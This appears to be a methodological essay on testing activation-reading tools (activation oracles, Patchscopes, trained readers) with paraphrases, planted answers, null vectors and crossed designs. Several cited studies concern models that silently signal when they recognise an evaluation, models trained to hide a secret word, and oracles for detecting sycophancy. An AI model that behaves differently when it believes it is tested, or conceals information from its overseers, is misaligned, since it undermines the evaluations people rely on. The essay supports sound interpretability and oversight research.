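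The options also have to be real alternatives for the subject model, which is easy to get wrong. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They used the symbol to label each response and checked whether an activation oracle could predict the label from earlier vectors. They asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

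Their data suggest that the two options, deployment and evaluation, weren't opposites. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the model wrote § in 99.7% of its answers. When the system prompt added that an enterprise customer was using the model in deployment, the rate was still 98.3%. When the prompt said instead that nobody was currently evaluating the model, the rate fell to 0.1%. Donnelly and colleagues note that a model in deployment can still be under evaluation. The oracle had to choose between two descriptions that could both be true, so "is it being evaluated or not?" would have matched the label more closely.

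### Asking in both orders

A model may favour an option because of its place in the question. Donnelly and colleagues therefore asked their question in both orders and also computed the mean. They scored each readout by the difference between the oracle's logits for "evaluation" and "deployment" (a logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability). Suppose the oracle adds a bonus $b$ to whichever option comes last, and let $m$ be its preference for "evaluation" apart from that bonus. Then

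$$d_{\text{last}} = m + b, \qquad d_{\text{first}} = m - b, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{last}} + d_{\text{first}}) = m,$$

where the subscript gives the position of "evaluation". If the two orders produce 0.9 and −0.3, for example, the answers contradict each other. The mean is 0.3, so the oracle leans slightly towards "evaluation", and the bonus for coming last is 0.6.

Averaging the two orders cancels the position effect only if the effect is the same size in both. It does not remove a preference for the word itself, which stays in $m$ along with the effect of the vector. Jo's baseline shows how large the word and position preferences can be together, but not how much each contributes. The study used only the order "walk or drive", so the oracle may have favoured "drive" because of the word itself or because it came last. A second run with "drive or walk" would have separated the two effects.

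The results of Donnelly and colleagues don't show that averaging helped. They compared 18 readouts, combining three depths in the network, two versions of the question (with and without an instruction to answer in one of the two words) and three scores (one for each word order, and their mean). The best readout used a single order, with "deployment" first, and had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a response with the symbol scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

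That is a weak argument against averaging, because AUC depends only on how the responses rank. If the oracle always adds the same amount to the score of the last option, every response's score shifts equally and the ranking doesn't change, so either order and their mean would have identical AUCs. But a constant shift can change an individual answer, which matters to a researcher who reads one answer for one vector.

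Even 0.632 is optimistic, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best readout using the same labels that scored it. When they picked the best of 18 readouts in the same way for the base model, which had no oracle training, its median was 0.580. With the oracle's winning wording, the base model scored 0.362, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its answers would raise that to 0.638, slightly above the oracle, but only someone who already had the labels would know to reverse them. Naming the options in the prompt limits which words the model can answer with, but a researcher still has to find out what each word tracks.

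### Telling the model that something has been injected

The other hint concerns the injection itself. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a model reports on its own activity, without a separate reader or placeholder. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

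To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded Claude's activity after "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average over other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a concept, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He added the vector at one layer while the model read and answered this question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-authored, includes the text of its own version of the prompt. The writer of that prompt claims to have found patterns in the model's neural activity that correspond to concepts, and to be able to inject these "thoughts" into the model's "mind".

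From the explanation, the model can learn what kind of event to report, that the content will be a concept, and that "yes" is a reasonable reply. As the main safeguard, Lindsey ran the same prompt with no injection. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With an injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

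The last condition matters because a model can also learn about an injection from its own output. In one trial with a later layer, Claude denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres, which anyone reading the reply could have inferred by that point.

Lindsey also changed the prompt. The results for Opus 4.1 are below.

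| Prompt | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the injection, then asks about an injected thought | 0 of 100 claim one | About 20% detect and name it |
| Same, but invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Not reported | 18% of 50 detect it |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation | 20% say yes | 42% of 50 say yes; 2 replies suggest real awareness |

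The second prompt tests a less interesting explanation of the successes. An injected "bread" vector may push the model to talk about bread, and claiming an injected thought may be the easiest way to do so. This prompt removes that reason for saying yes by letting the model mention bread whether it says yes or no. The rate hardly changed, which counts against the explanation.

The third prompt comes closest to testing the effect of announcing the injection, because it used the same layer and strength as the main experiment. Without the explanation, the model said yes in a fifth of the trials with no injection. The injection roughly doubled that rate, but only two replies pointed to the concept. The comparison isn't clean, because Lindsey also changed the question, and asking about "anything unusual" invites a much wider range of replies than asking about "an injected thought".

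The sensitivity index $d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$ is a standard way to test whether the explanation made the model better at detecting the vector or only changed how readily it says yes. Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Merely saying yes more often raises both rates and leaves $d'$ roughly the same. For the unexplained question, a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 20% give $d' \approx 0.6$. For the explained one, a hit rate of 20% and the pessimistic false-alarm rate of 3% give $d' \approx 1.0$. The true value is probably higher, since some replies will have detected an injection but failed to name it correctly. This suggests a real gain in sensitivity, as Lindsey concluded from the transcripts, but with 50 trials per condition the two values are within sampling error of each other.

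Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Latent Introspection*. They injected concepts into the earlier context of an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which denied the injection in its written answers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI models works, sensitivity to the injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A change that merely made the model more agreeable should have raised both.

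Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found clear signs of detection inside the network that weakened in the final layers. *qwen introspection*, an earlier blog post on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, likewise finds that the last layers seem to suppress reports of detection. A denial under an uninformative prompt is therefore poor evidence that the vector had no effect.

The injection could also make a model say yes to everything, for instance by making it less sure of its answers. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination on open models, raises this explanation again. Lindsey ran the control on only one model, so researchers who use another should repeat it.

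The choice of model also affects the false-alarm rate. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Models that had received only their initial training on text did too, and none of these made more correct identifications than false alarms. Macar and colleagues found no false positives across a variety of prompts, and detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained role as an assistant. They conclude that the ability emerges largely from the later stages of training. A zero false-alarm rate for one model and one announcement may not hold if either changes.

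### Detecting an injection is not naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier than the right ones. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept.

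Lindsey's results contain similar default answers. When the refusal-avoiding version of Claude Opus 4 raised a false alarm, the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant". He also injected random vectors, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 rarely noticed them. It claimed an injection in only 9 of 100 trials even when the random vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting. The words it gave for random vectors and for reversed concept vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up, although the detection itself may have been genuine.

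"Apple" therefore plays the same role in these experiments as "drive" does in Jo's. The model tends to say it when it has to name something, so it is weak evidence for an injected apple, whereas a correct "constellations" is strong evidence. Detecting an injected thought and identifying it need separate scores. Macar and colleagues use one grading prompt for detection and a stricter one for detection with identification, which requires the model to report an injected thought about the right word or a closely related one. For most interpretation work, only the name matters, because the researcher already knows that a vector is there. Telling the model that a vector is there can still be worthwhile if it improves the naming, but a higher rate of "yes, I notice something" doesn't show that the naming has improved.

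### When the model has practised

Training can make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts. The training examples included trials with no injection or with random noise, where the correct reply was that nothing was there. The five questions ranged from "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" to a request for an "introspection check" that mentions only anomalies. On 121 new concepts, their best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, with no false alarms.

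Naming also improved, but its rate stayed below the detection rate. The same model named 71.2% of the concepts, so it gave a wrong name or none for about a quarter of its detections. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43.3% and 29.1%. When the prompt falsely announced a different concept, the trained Gemma 2 9B still identified the injected one 89% of the time.

The skill was mostly limited to vectors similar to those used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by several other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine of about 0.7 or more), and almost none of the others. A trained model's "no" therefore means only that nothing resembling its training vectors was present.

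The false alarm rate wasn't always zero either. In a separate test on Gemma, it ranged from 4% to 6% depending on which token received the vector, and a version trained with injections a quarter of the way through the network gave a false alarm on every clean trial. The training also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the added training by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% with no loss of detection.

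## Testing the template with paraphrases and planted answers

A simple way to test a template is to reword it and inject the same vector again. If the readout changes, the wording influenced at least one of the two readouts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran such a test in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which they posted in September 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

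They used six questions: a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product, and a star's constellation. Each question had an original template, such as "The official currency of x", and four paraphrases written by Claude 4 Sonnet. They also wrote two templates by hand that suggest a wrong answer, one tentatively ("I think the official currency is the …, but I'm not sure") and one firmly ("The official currency must be the …"). They drew the wrong answer at random from the other answers to the same question.

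All seven templates were tested on two readers. Patchscopes received only the vector from the last token of the source text. The other reader, fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions, received the vectors from every token. All vectors came from layer 15, and a readout counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

### Why the smaller drop isn't the better result

Averaged over the questions and paraphrases, accuracy changed by −0.044 for the trained reader and by −0.014 for Patchscopes. The accuracies that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B suggest that Patchscopes is not three times as robust, despite the smaller change.

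| | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the six questions | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.83 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.095 | 0.61 |
| Mean change with paraphrases | −0.014 | −0.044 |
| Change relative to the mean | −15% | −7% |

Patchscopes started with an accuracy of less than a tenth of a point, so its absolute loss could only be small. Relative to starting accuracy, it lost about twice as much as the trained reader. Another table in the paper gives slightly higher Patchscopes accuracies for this layer, which would make the relative loss 12%. Li and colleagues warn that Patchscopes might vary more if the test covered more layers.

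A change of 0.014 may also be noise. They reran their main Patchscopes experiment, which covers 15 source layers, with the same wording but with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors. The average accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

The largest effect was on the food question, where accuracy fell by as much as 60% when "The birthplace of origin for x" became "The birthplace of x". The question has only 36 items. With the original template, the trained reader got about 11 right and Patchscopes about 3, so the fall amounts to seven answers at most. Even if every changed answer went from right to wrong, a paired sign test would give a p-value of roughly 0.02, and this was the worst of 24 combinations of question and paraphrase for each reader. The result is good evidence that small edits can matter, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

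Some of the paraphrases also change the question. "Naples" is a reasonable answer to "The birthplace of pizza", but it scores zero because the expected answer is a country. "The company which developed x" became "The creator of x", which could just as well be a person. Li and colleagues count all such losses as sensitivity to phrasing. Running each paraphrase as ordinary text, with the name written out where the vector would go, can help separate changes in the question from sensitivity to phrasing. If the answers already differ in ordinary text, the paraphrase has changed the question and doesn't belong in the test.

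### One coin, seven templates

Li and colleagues print the readouts for one source text, "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin." The table summarizes each one.

| Template | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| The official currency of x | The fifty-cent coin | UAE dirham |
| The monetary unit of x | New Zealand dollar | A peso, then the US dollar |
| The legal tender of x | The fifty-cent coin | A quiz question about countries |
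| The national currency of x | The fifty-cent coin | A peso, then the Philippines |
| What is the official currency? x | New Zealand dollar | Dominican peso |
| The same, plus "I think" it is the Forint | New Zealand dollar, "not the Forint" | Unsure, mentions Saudi Arabia |
| The same, plus it "must be" the Shekel | "indeed the Shekel" | CFA franc |

The trained reader got the wrong answer here with its original template and the right one with two of the four paraphrases. Gains and losses like these can cancel out in average accuracy. If a reader answers 61 of 100 questions correctly with one template and 57 with another, it may have lost four correct answers, or it may have lost 24 and gained 20. In the second case, 44 of the 100 answers depend on the wording, although accuracy differs by only four points. A paraphrase test should therefore report how often the readouts for the same vector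 agree, as well as each template's accuracy.

Patchscopes never mentioned New Zealand. Its readouts are about currencies, as the templates are, but nothing in them points to the source text. A reader that fails this way can look stable under rewording because it is wrong every time. It can also score by luck. If the expected answer was "dollar", the readout that went from the peso to the US dollar counted as correct.

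### What a planted answer can reveal

Across all the questions, planting a wrong answer lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing did, especially for the trained reader. Patchscopes usually gave a wrong answer with either kind of suggestion. Li and colleagues conclude that a readout can depend more on the template's contents than on the vector. The Shekel is a clear example, since neither New Zealand nor its coin could have suggested it.

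The coin example is less clear about the effect of firmness. The tentative template suggested the Forint and the firm one the Shekel, so the different result could be due to the phrasing, the currency or chance. Testing each currency in each phrasing, for many vectors, would help separate these explanations. The tentative template for an athlete's position also mixes the two phrasings: "I think the position must be …, but I'm not sure". Because the suggestions follow a full question, the right baseline is the paraphrase with the same question and no suggestion, not the original template.

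Experiments with ordinary prompts suggest that the firmness with which a planted answer is worded may affect the model's description. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how suggestions sway models' answers about African-language content, found that assertive framing shifted answers by 9.2 to 47.0 percentage points across seven models. Telling models to "verify independently" made them choose the suggested answer less often on average, but it nearly doubled the additional effect of assertive phrasing, from 20.5 to 40.2 points. Someone who adds "answer only from the vector" to a template should likewise test that sentence before relying on it.

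Accuracy is also the wrong score for a planted answer. Patchscopes ignored both suggestions about the coin and was wrong anyway, so its accuracy can't reveal whether a suggestion had any influence. A better measure is how much more often the reader gives the planted answer $a$ than it would have done without the suggestion. If $T_a$ is the template $T$ with $a$ planted in it, this pull is

$$\text{pull}(a, v) = p(a \mid T_a, v) - p(a \mid T, v).$$

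Planting the same answer for vectors where it is right helps show whether a reader's agreement depends on the vector. Suppose (the figures are invented) a reader agrees that the currency must be the Shekel for 90% of vectors from texts about Israel and 85% of vectors from texts about other countries. Its agreement then provides almost no information about the vector, even though it is usually correct for Israel.

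A reader's rejection of a wrong suggestion is weaker evidence about what the vector contains than it looks. Li and colleagues observed that readers reject wrong suggestions more often for common entities, such as the United States, than for less common ones, such as Ukraine. This would be expected if the reader takes only the country from the vector and uses its own knowledge to overrule the suggestion, so the coin vector may not have carried "dollar" at all.

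### Crossing vectors with templates

Neither test so far shows how much of a readout depends on the vector overall. For that, a researcher can put many vectors through many templates in every combination, generate several readouts for each pair, and score them all in the same way. For a closed question, the score can be the log-odds of one answer over the other. For a free description, it can be a grader's rating of how strongly the text expresses the property of interest. Let $Y_{vtr}$ be the score of readout $r$ for vector $v$ and template $t$:

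$$Y_{vtr} = \mu + a_v + b_t + c_{vt} + e_{vtr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_v$ is the effect of the vector and $b_t$ the effect of the template. The interaction, $c_{vt}$, is the extra effect of a particular template on a particular vector, and $e_{vtr}$ is the variation between repeated readouts. If these effects are independent, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{vt}^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

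Psychologists developed this approach, called generalizability theory, in the early 1970s for tests with human raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts it to language-model evaluations and adds terms for the model and the sampling temperature.

The following scores are invented. Each of three vectors is tested with each of three templates, with two readouts for each combination. A grader rates each readout from 0 to 10 for how positive a sentiment it describes.

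| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 7 |
| Vector B | 10, 8 | 6, 4 | 2, 0 | 5 |
| Vector C | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The split comes from four mean squares, which measure the spread of the row means, of the column means, of what remains in each cell after removing the row and column effects, and of the repeats within a cell. With $n_v = 3$ vectors, $n_t = 3$ templates and $n_r = 2$ repeats, they are $MS_v = 24$, $MS_t = 24$, $MS_{vt} = 8$ and $MS_e = 2$. Then

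$$\sigma_e^2 = MS_e = 2, \qquad \sigma_{vt}^2 = \frac{MS_{vt} - MS_e}{n_r} = 3,$$

$$\sigma_v^2 = \frac{MS_v - MS_{vt}}{n_t n_r} \approx 2.7, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{MS_t - MS_{vt}}{n_v n_r} \approx 2.7.$$

Only about 26% of the variance is due to the vector. The template accounts for another 26%, the interaction between the two for 29%, and the repeats for 19%. The template effect alone would not change how the vectors rank, since it raises or lowers all of them together. But the interaction does change the ranking. Template 1 makes B the most positive vector, while template 3 ties it with C for the least positive.

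The same variances predict what more data would buy. When a researcher ranks vectors by their average over $n_t$ templates with $n_r$ readouts each, the share of the variance in those averages that reflects real differences between the vectors is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_{vt}^2/n_t + \sigma_e^2/(n_t n_r)}.$$

One readout from one template gives $G \approx 0.35$. Ten readouts from that template raise it to 0.45, but more repeats could not raise it above 0.47, because they don't reduce the interaction. Five templates with one readout each give 0.73 with half as many readouts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures a similar ceiling for coding benchmarks. Judging a vector by its absolute score, rather than comparing it with others, requires adding $\sigma_t^2/n_t$ to the denominator, which lowers the figure for five templates to about 0.63.

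A real test needs far more than three vectors and three templates, since variances estimated from so few are very uncertain. Some choices in the design also decide whether the result means anything:

- Every vector has to meet the same templates. *Brittlebench* (2026) gives each test item its own set of altered prompts, and its share for the prompt is therefore only an upper bound on the effect of the wording.
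- Each pair needs repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs, because with one run the interaction and the noise are impossible to tell apart. This applies even to a reader that always writes its most probable token, as the effect of running order on Patchscopes shows.
- The vectors should include some that are known to differ in the property. If they are all alike, $\sigma_v^2$ will be small however good the template is.
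- The templates must ask the same question. Messing requires variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring fixed. A request for a definition and a request for repetition therefore belong in separate tests.
- If a language model grades the readouts, the grader is another source of variation. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

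In Messing's tests on MMLU, four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, but he also cites work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. For vectors, wording made a large difference in Jo's car-wash test. Because the effect of wording varies so much between settings, a figure from another setting can't replace a measurement on injected vectors.

### Partial measurements from 2026

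Two papers on trained readers report some evidence about whether descriptions stay consistent across wordings. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to describe SAE features, always with the same prompt, which ends in "The target concept is:". They report that their reader is robust to changes in this prompt. This is plausible because, with the prompt fixed during training, only the vector could help the model predict the right description.

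Their measure is the share of features for which a language model judges that the readout agrees with a reference label. With the default prompt, it was 52.3% on one set of 1,000 features. If another prompt scored the same, the two prompts could agree with the label on exactly the same features, or on sets that overlap in as few as 4.6% of all features. The grader also accepts descriptions that are broader or narrower than the label. A stable average is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a given feature gets the same description under different prompts.

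Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that several of their metrics depended on how they phrased the question. Activation oracles built on Qwen often answered "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.83. They found AUC much less sensitive to phrasing than accuracy, and recommend it for yes-or-no questions.

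In the crossed model, a phrasing that makes "No" more likely for every vector changes only $b_t$, so the ranking of the vectors and the AUC stay the same. An interaction between template and vector changes the ranking, so AUC does not correct for a template that elicits wrong answers about particular vectors.

Bauer and colleagues also tried a filter based on agreement. They sampled ten answers from the oracle about a word that another model had learned to keep secret. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of the ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Repeated sampling addresses $\sigma_e^2$. Applying the same filter to ten paraphrases would be a useful experiment, because it would also catch answers that depend on one wording.

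*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with deliberately trained quirks, comes closest to a fully crossed design. It combines layers, source texts and variants of the oracle's question, and runs a model that interprets the readouts three separate times for each combination. One of its checks shows why results for individual combinations are worth checking. When the study graded readouts from one model against a different model's quirk, up to 6.4% passed at layer 7, almost entirely because of one source text about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

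### Bias that all the wordings share

Templates that paraphrase the same question should produce the same answer, so disagreement between them is a reason to distrust a readout. Agreement is a much weaker reason to trust it, because in the crossed model a bias that affects all the templates equally shifts the overall mean $\mu$ without changing the variances. For example, adding 1 to every score in a table like the one above would leave all four variances unchanged.

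The oracles' tendency to answer "No" is a bias of this kind. An oracle with this bias could answer "No" to "Is the model being sycophantic?", "Is this reply sycophantic?" and "Does the model flatter the user?" for any vector. Three more paraphrases would make the result look firmer without revealing the bias. The set also needs questions that reverse the correct answer, such as "Is the model giving its honest opinion?". An oracle that reads the vector should switch to "Yes" on these, while one with a fixed preference will contradict itself. Donnelly and colleagues used two word orders, which can expose a preference for the last option in the same way.

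Reversed questions don't reveal when the reader answers from its own knowledge, because it can do so consistently under every wording. These answers also change with the vector, so they count towards $\sigma_v^2$ and make the template look better than it is.

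## Running the template with no vector or the wrong one

Unlike a paraphrase test, this test keeps the template and changes what goes into the placeholder. If the readout stays the same when the vector is missing or comes from somewhere else, the original vector had little effect on it. Each replacement in the table shares a different property with the original run.

| In the placeholder | What stays the same | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
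|---|---|---|---|
| The placeholder's own state | The template | Answers that the template suggests by itself | The placeholder token has a meaning, and no injection disturbs the reader |
| A zero vector | The template and the place of the injection | Answers that remain without the placeholder's meaning | No ordinary token has such a state |
| The average of many vectors | Also whatever vectors from that layer share | Answers that a typical vector would produce | It keeps anything the averaged texts have in common |
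| A random vector of equal length | The template, place and strength of the injection | Effects of any disturbance of that size | Its direction is unlike that of a natural vector |
| A vector from unrelated text | Also the natural form of the vector | The reader's default answer | It may still carry a trace of the property |
| A vector from another test item | Also the kind of text and the range of answers | Whether the readout depends on this item | The two items may share an answer |

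The effect of a zero vector depends on the injection method. Patchscopes overwrites the placeholder's state, so a zero vector sets that state to zero. If the method adds the vector instead, a zero vector has the same effect as no injection. Karvonen and colleagues also rescale each vector, but a zero vector stays zero at any scale.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) averages the vectors for 100 words and subtracts this mean from the vector for a single word, to isolate what is specific to that word. The same mean can serve as a null vector, which should carry no information about the question. It may need scaling up, because the differences between the 100 vectors partly cancel, making the mean shorter. If all the words were nouns, the mean could also contain the information that it stands for a noun.

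Random vectors take little compute to generate, so there is little reason to use only one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a study of vectors that change a model's behaviour, draws five from a normal distribution, scales each to the length of the real vector, and uses the same five for every item and template. When results were pooled over many items, the choice of random vector made little difference. For one answer format, the mean standardised effect of the real vectors ranged from 4.84 to 5.06, depending on which random vector served as the control.

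Single conditions can vary far more. *GEMS* (2026), another steering study, measured how often a vector made a set of target words more likely. For random vectors, that share ranged from 10% to 76% across 18 conditions with three random draws. The real vectors averaged 77%, so comparing them with only the highest random condition would have hidden their effect.

Vectors from unrelated text avoid the strangeness of random ones, and Jo used them as the baseline for the car-wash question. But they can still carry the property being asked about. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide a secret word and then gave them unrelated requests. Probes could still identify the word from the models' vectors with nearly perfect accuracy. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the probes may have recognised each fine-tuned model rather than the word.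 Either way, a vector from the same model processing a recipe is a poor control for the question "What word is this model hiding?". A vector from the original model, or from one that hides a different word, would be safer.

A vector from another test item is often the most demanding control. Sometimes it needs no new readouts, because a researcher can grade the existing ones against the answers for other items, as *The Model Organism Lottery* did. That study excluded the pairing of a cake-baking quirk with an Italian-food quirk because the two shared source texts.

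Shuffling can also fail when some items keep their own vectors. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) paired items whose prompts had the same length, but 13 items had no such partner and received their own vectors, so the study repeated the control on the 383 items that had partners. It also sent a model's own vectors back through the injection code. Accuracy was 0.0884, the same as with no injection, which showed that the code itself did not lower accuracy.

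A vector computed from several others needs a further control to check whether one of them would produce the same description alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines word vectors so that the result should stand for the word that completes an analogy. If that word is "queen", the vector for "woman" might be enough to evoke it. The control is to generate descriptions of one input word's vector by itself. In cases where those descriptions never mentioned the target word, 77% to 82% of the descriptions of the combined vector still did, which is good evidence that the combination mattered.

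### Why a blank vector may not be blank

A reader given a zero or random vector may behave differently because the input is abnormal, not because information is missing. In the Pythia study, accuracy was 0.0884 without any injection and zero with random vectors of normal length, so the vectors stopped the model from giving correct answers it could otherwise give.

Models can even identify some disturbances. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether models can tell random noise from dropout, which sets some of the numbers to zero. Because the disturbance might just push a model towards one of the two words in the question, the study also keeps the disturbance but asks about "Foo" and "Bar", or "Vanilla" and "Chocolate". The same check is worth adding whenever a random vector is the baseline for a closed question.

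Comparing against random vectors can make a reader look better than it is. In a hypothetical test on currencies, the right answer is "dollar" for 40% of the countries. The reader outputs "dollar" for every real vector and nonsense for random ones, so it scores 40% with the real vectors and 0% with the random ones. It would still score 40% if the countries' vectors were shuffled, because it never uses them to tell one country from another.

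Each null vector tests something different, so no single one is enough. An untouched placeholder shows the bias from the prompt's wording, a random vector shows the effect of a disturbance of that size, and a shuffled vector shows how well the reader can score without information about the particular item. If all three give similar results, the choice among them matters little. Otherwise, the shuffled vector is usually the fairest comparison for a test with known answers.

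### Giving the model the text instead of the vector

None of these controls shows whether the vector provided anything beyond the text that produced it. Li and colleagues tested this with the same six questions they used for their paraphrases. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the source text and the template as plain text, with no vector. The scores below are averages over the six questions.

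| Model | Text only | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The trained reader beat the text-only model on some questions. With Llama, it scored 0.84 against 0.76 on an athlete's sport and 0.66 against 0.59 on the athlete's position. But the trained reader had learned to answer briefly, while the text-only model sometimes needed more than the 20 tokens that were scored. Patchscopes also had an advantage, because it could try each vector at all of the reader's layers, but it still scored much lower.

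The trained reader had no access to the source text, so anything specific to an item must have reached it through the vectors. But the result shows that the reader could have achieved its score even if the vectors contained no information beyond the text. A benchmark like this can therefore show that information about the input survives in the vector, but not that the reader has extracted anything about how the subject model processed that input.

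On other tasks, the reader can do better than a model given only the text. Bauer and colleagues asked activation oracles why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With vectors from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, higher than an ordinary model with the full text. With only the final token's vector, it scored 1.26. A text-only baseline is therefore most informative when the reader gets enough vectors to perform well.

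### Recovering the text from the vector

Equal scores could still be a coincidence if the vectors didn't preserve the text well enough. Li and colleagues therefore deliberately used text inversion to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from layer 15 vectors, using 8.8 million passages from the web-search dataset MS MARCO, then gave the reconstruction and the question to a model that received no vectors.

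Reconstruction from the vectors of every token was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The best score from a single vector was 13. For example, one source text was about a move into Pizza Hut Park in 2005. The best single-vector reconstruction changed this to the Emirates Stadium, and another changed it to the Toyota Center in 2007. Someone asked to name the sport could still infer football from the Emirates Stadium, but the Toyota Center is a basketball arena.

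An ordinary Llama model given the full reconstruction averaged 0.64 over the six questions, and the trained reader averaged 0.61 from the same layer. The average with the best reconstruction from one vector was about 0.31. Patchscopes averaged only about 0.10 at that layer with a single target layer, but 0.38 with its usual procedure.

In Li and colleagues' table, the trained reader beat inversion on both athlete questions when both methods used one layer, with 0.68 against 0.58 for position and 0.83 against 0.76 for sport, although the paper says inversion always wins in that setting. The experiment shows that the vectors contain enough of the text for most of the reader's success to have come from rebuilding the text internally, but it can't show that the reader does this.

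### Invented people with known facts

To separate the subject model's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the subject model had learned, so they built a dataset called PersonaQA.

1. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game.
2. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person.
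3. They fine-tuned the subject model, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, on these texts. The reader never saw them.
4. They gave the subject model "My name is" followed by a person's name, and took the vectors.
5. The reader received the vectors in a template such as "The country of origin for x".

In the original version, the facts fit the names' stereotypes. The shuffled version keeps the names but reassigns the facts, and the fantasy version uses invented names and answers. The percentages are how often each method gave the right country.

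| Version | Example | Text only | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, cricket | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, skiing | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because a model with no access to the biographies gets 36% from the names alone. On the shuffled set, the trained reader almost never found the country that the subject model had learned. When Li and colleagues graded the same kind of readouts against the original answers, which the subject model had not been taught, 94% matched. The reader output "Pakistan" when given a vector for Mohammad Aziz from a model trained to place him in France. The vector conveyed the name, and the country apparently came from the reader's own knowledge.

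The 94% is strangely high, since the reader matched the same answers only 72% of the time when the subject model had learned them. A difference in set-up or an unstable reader could explain this, so the exact figure may be unreliable. But the gap between 94% and 3% is too large for this to change the conclusion.

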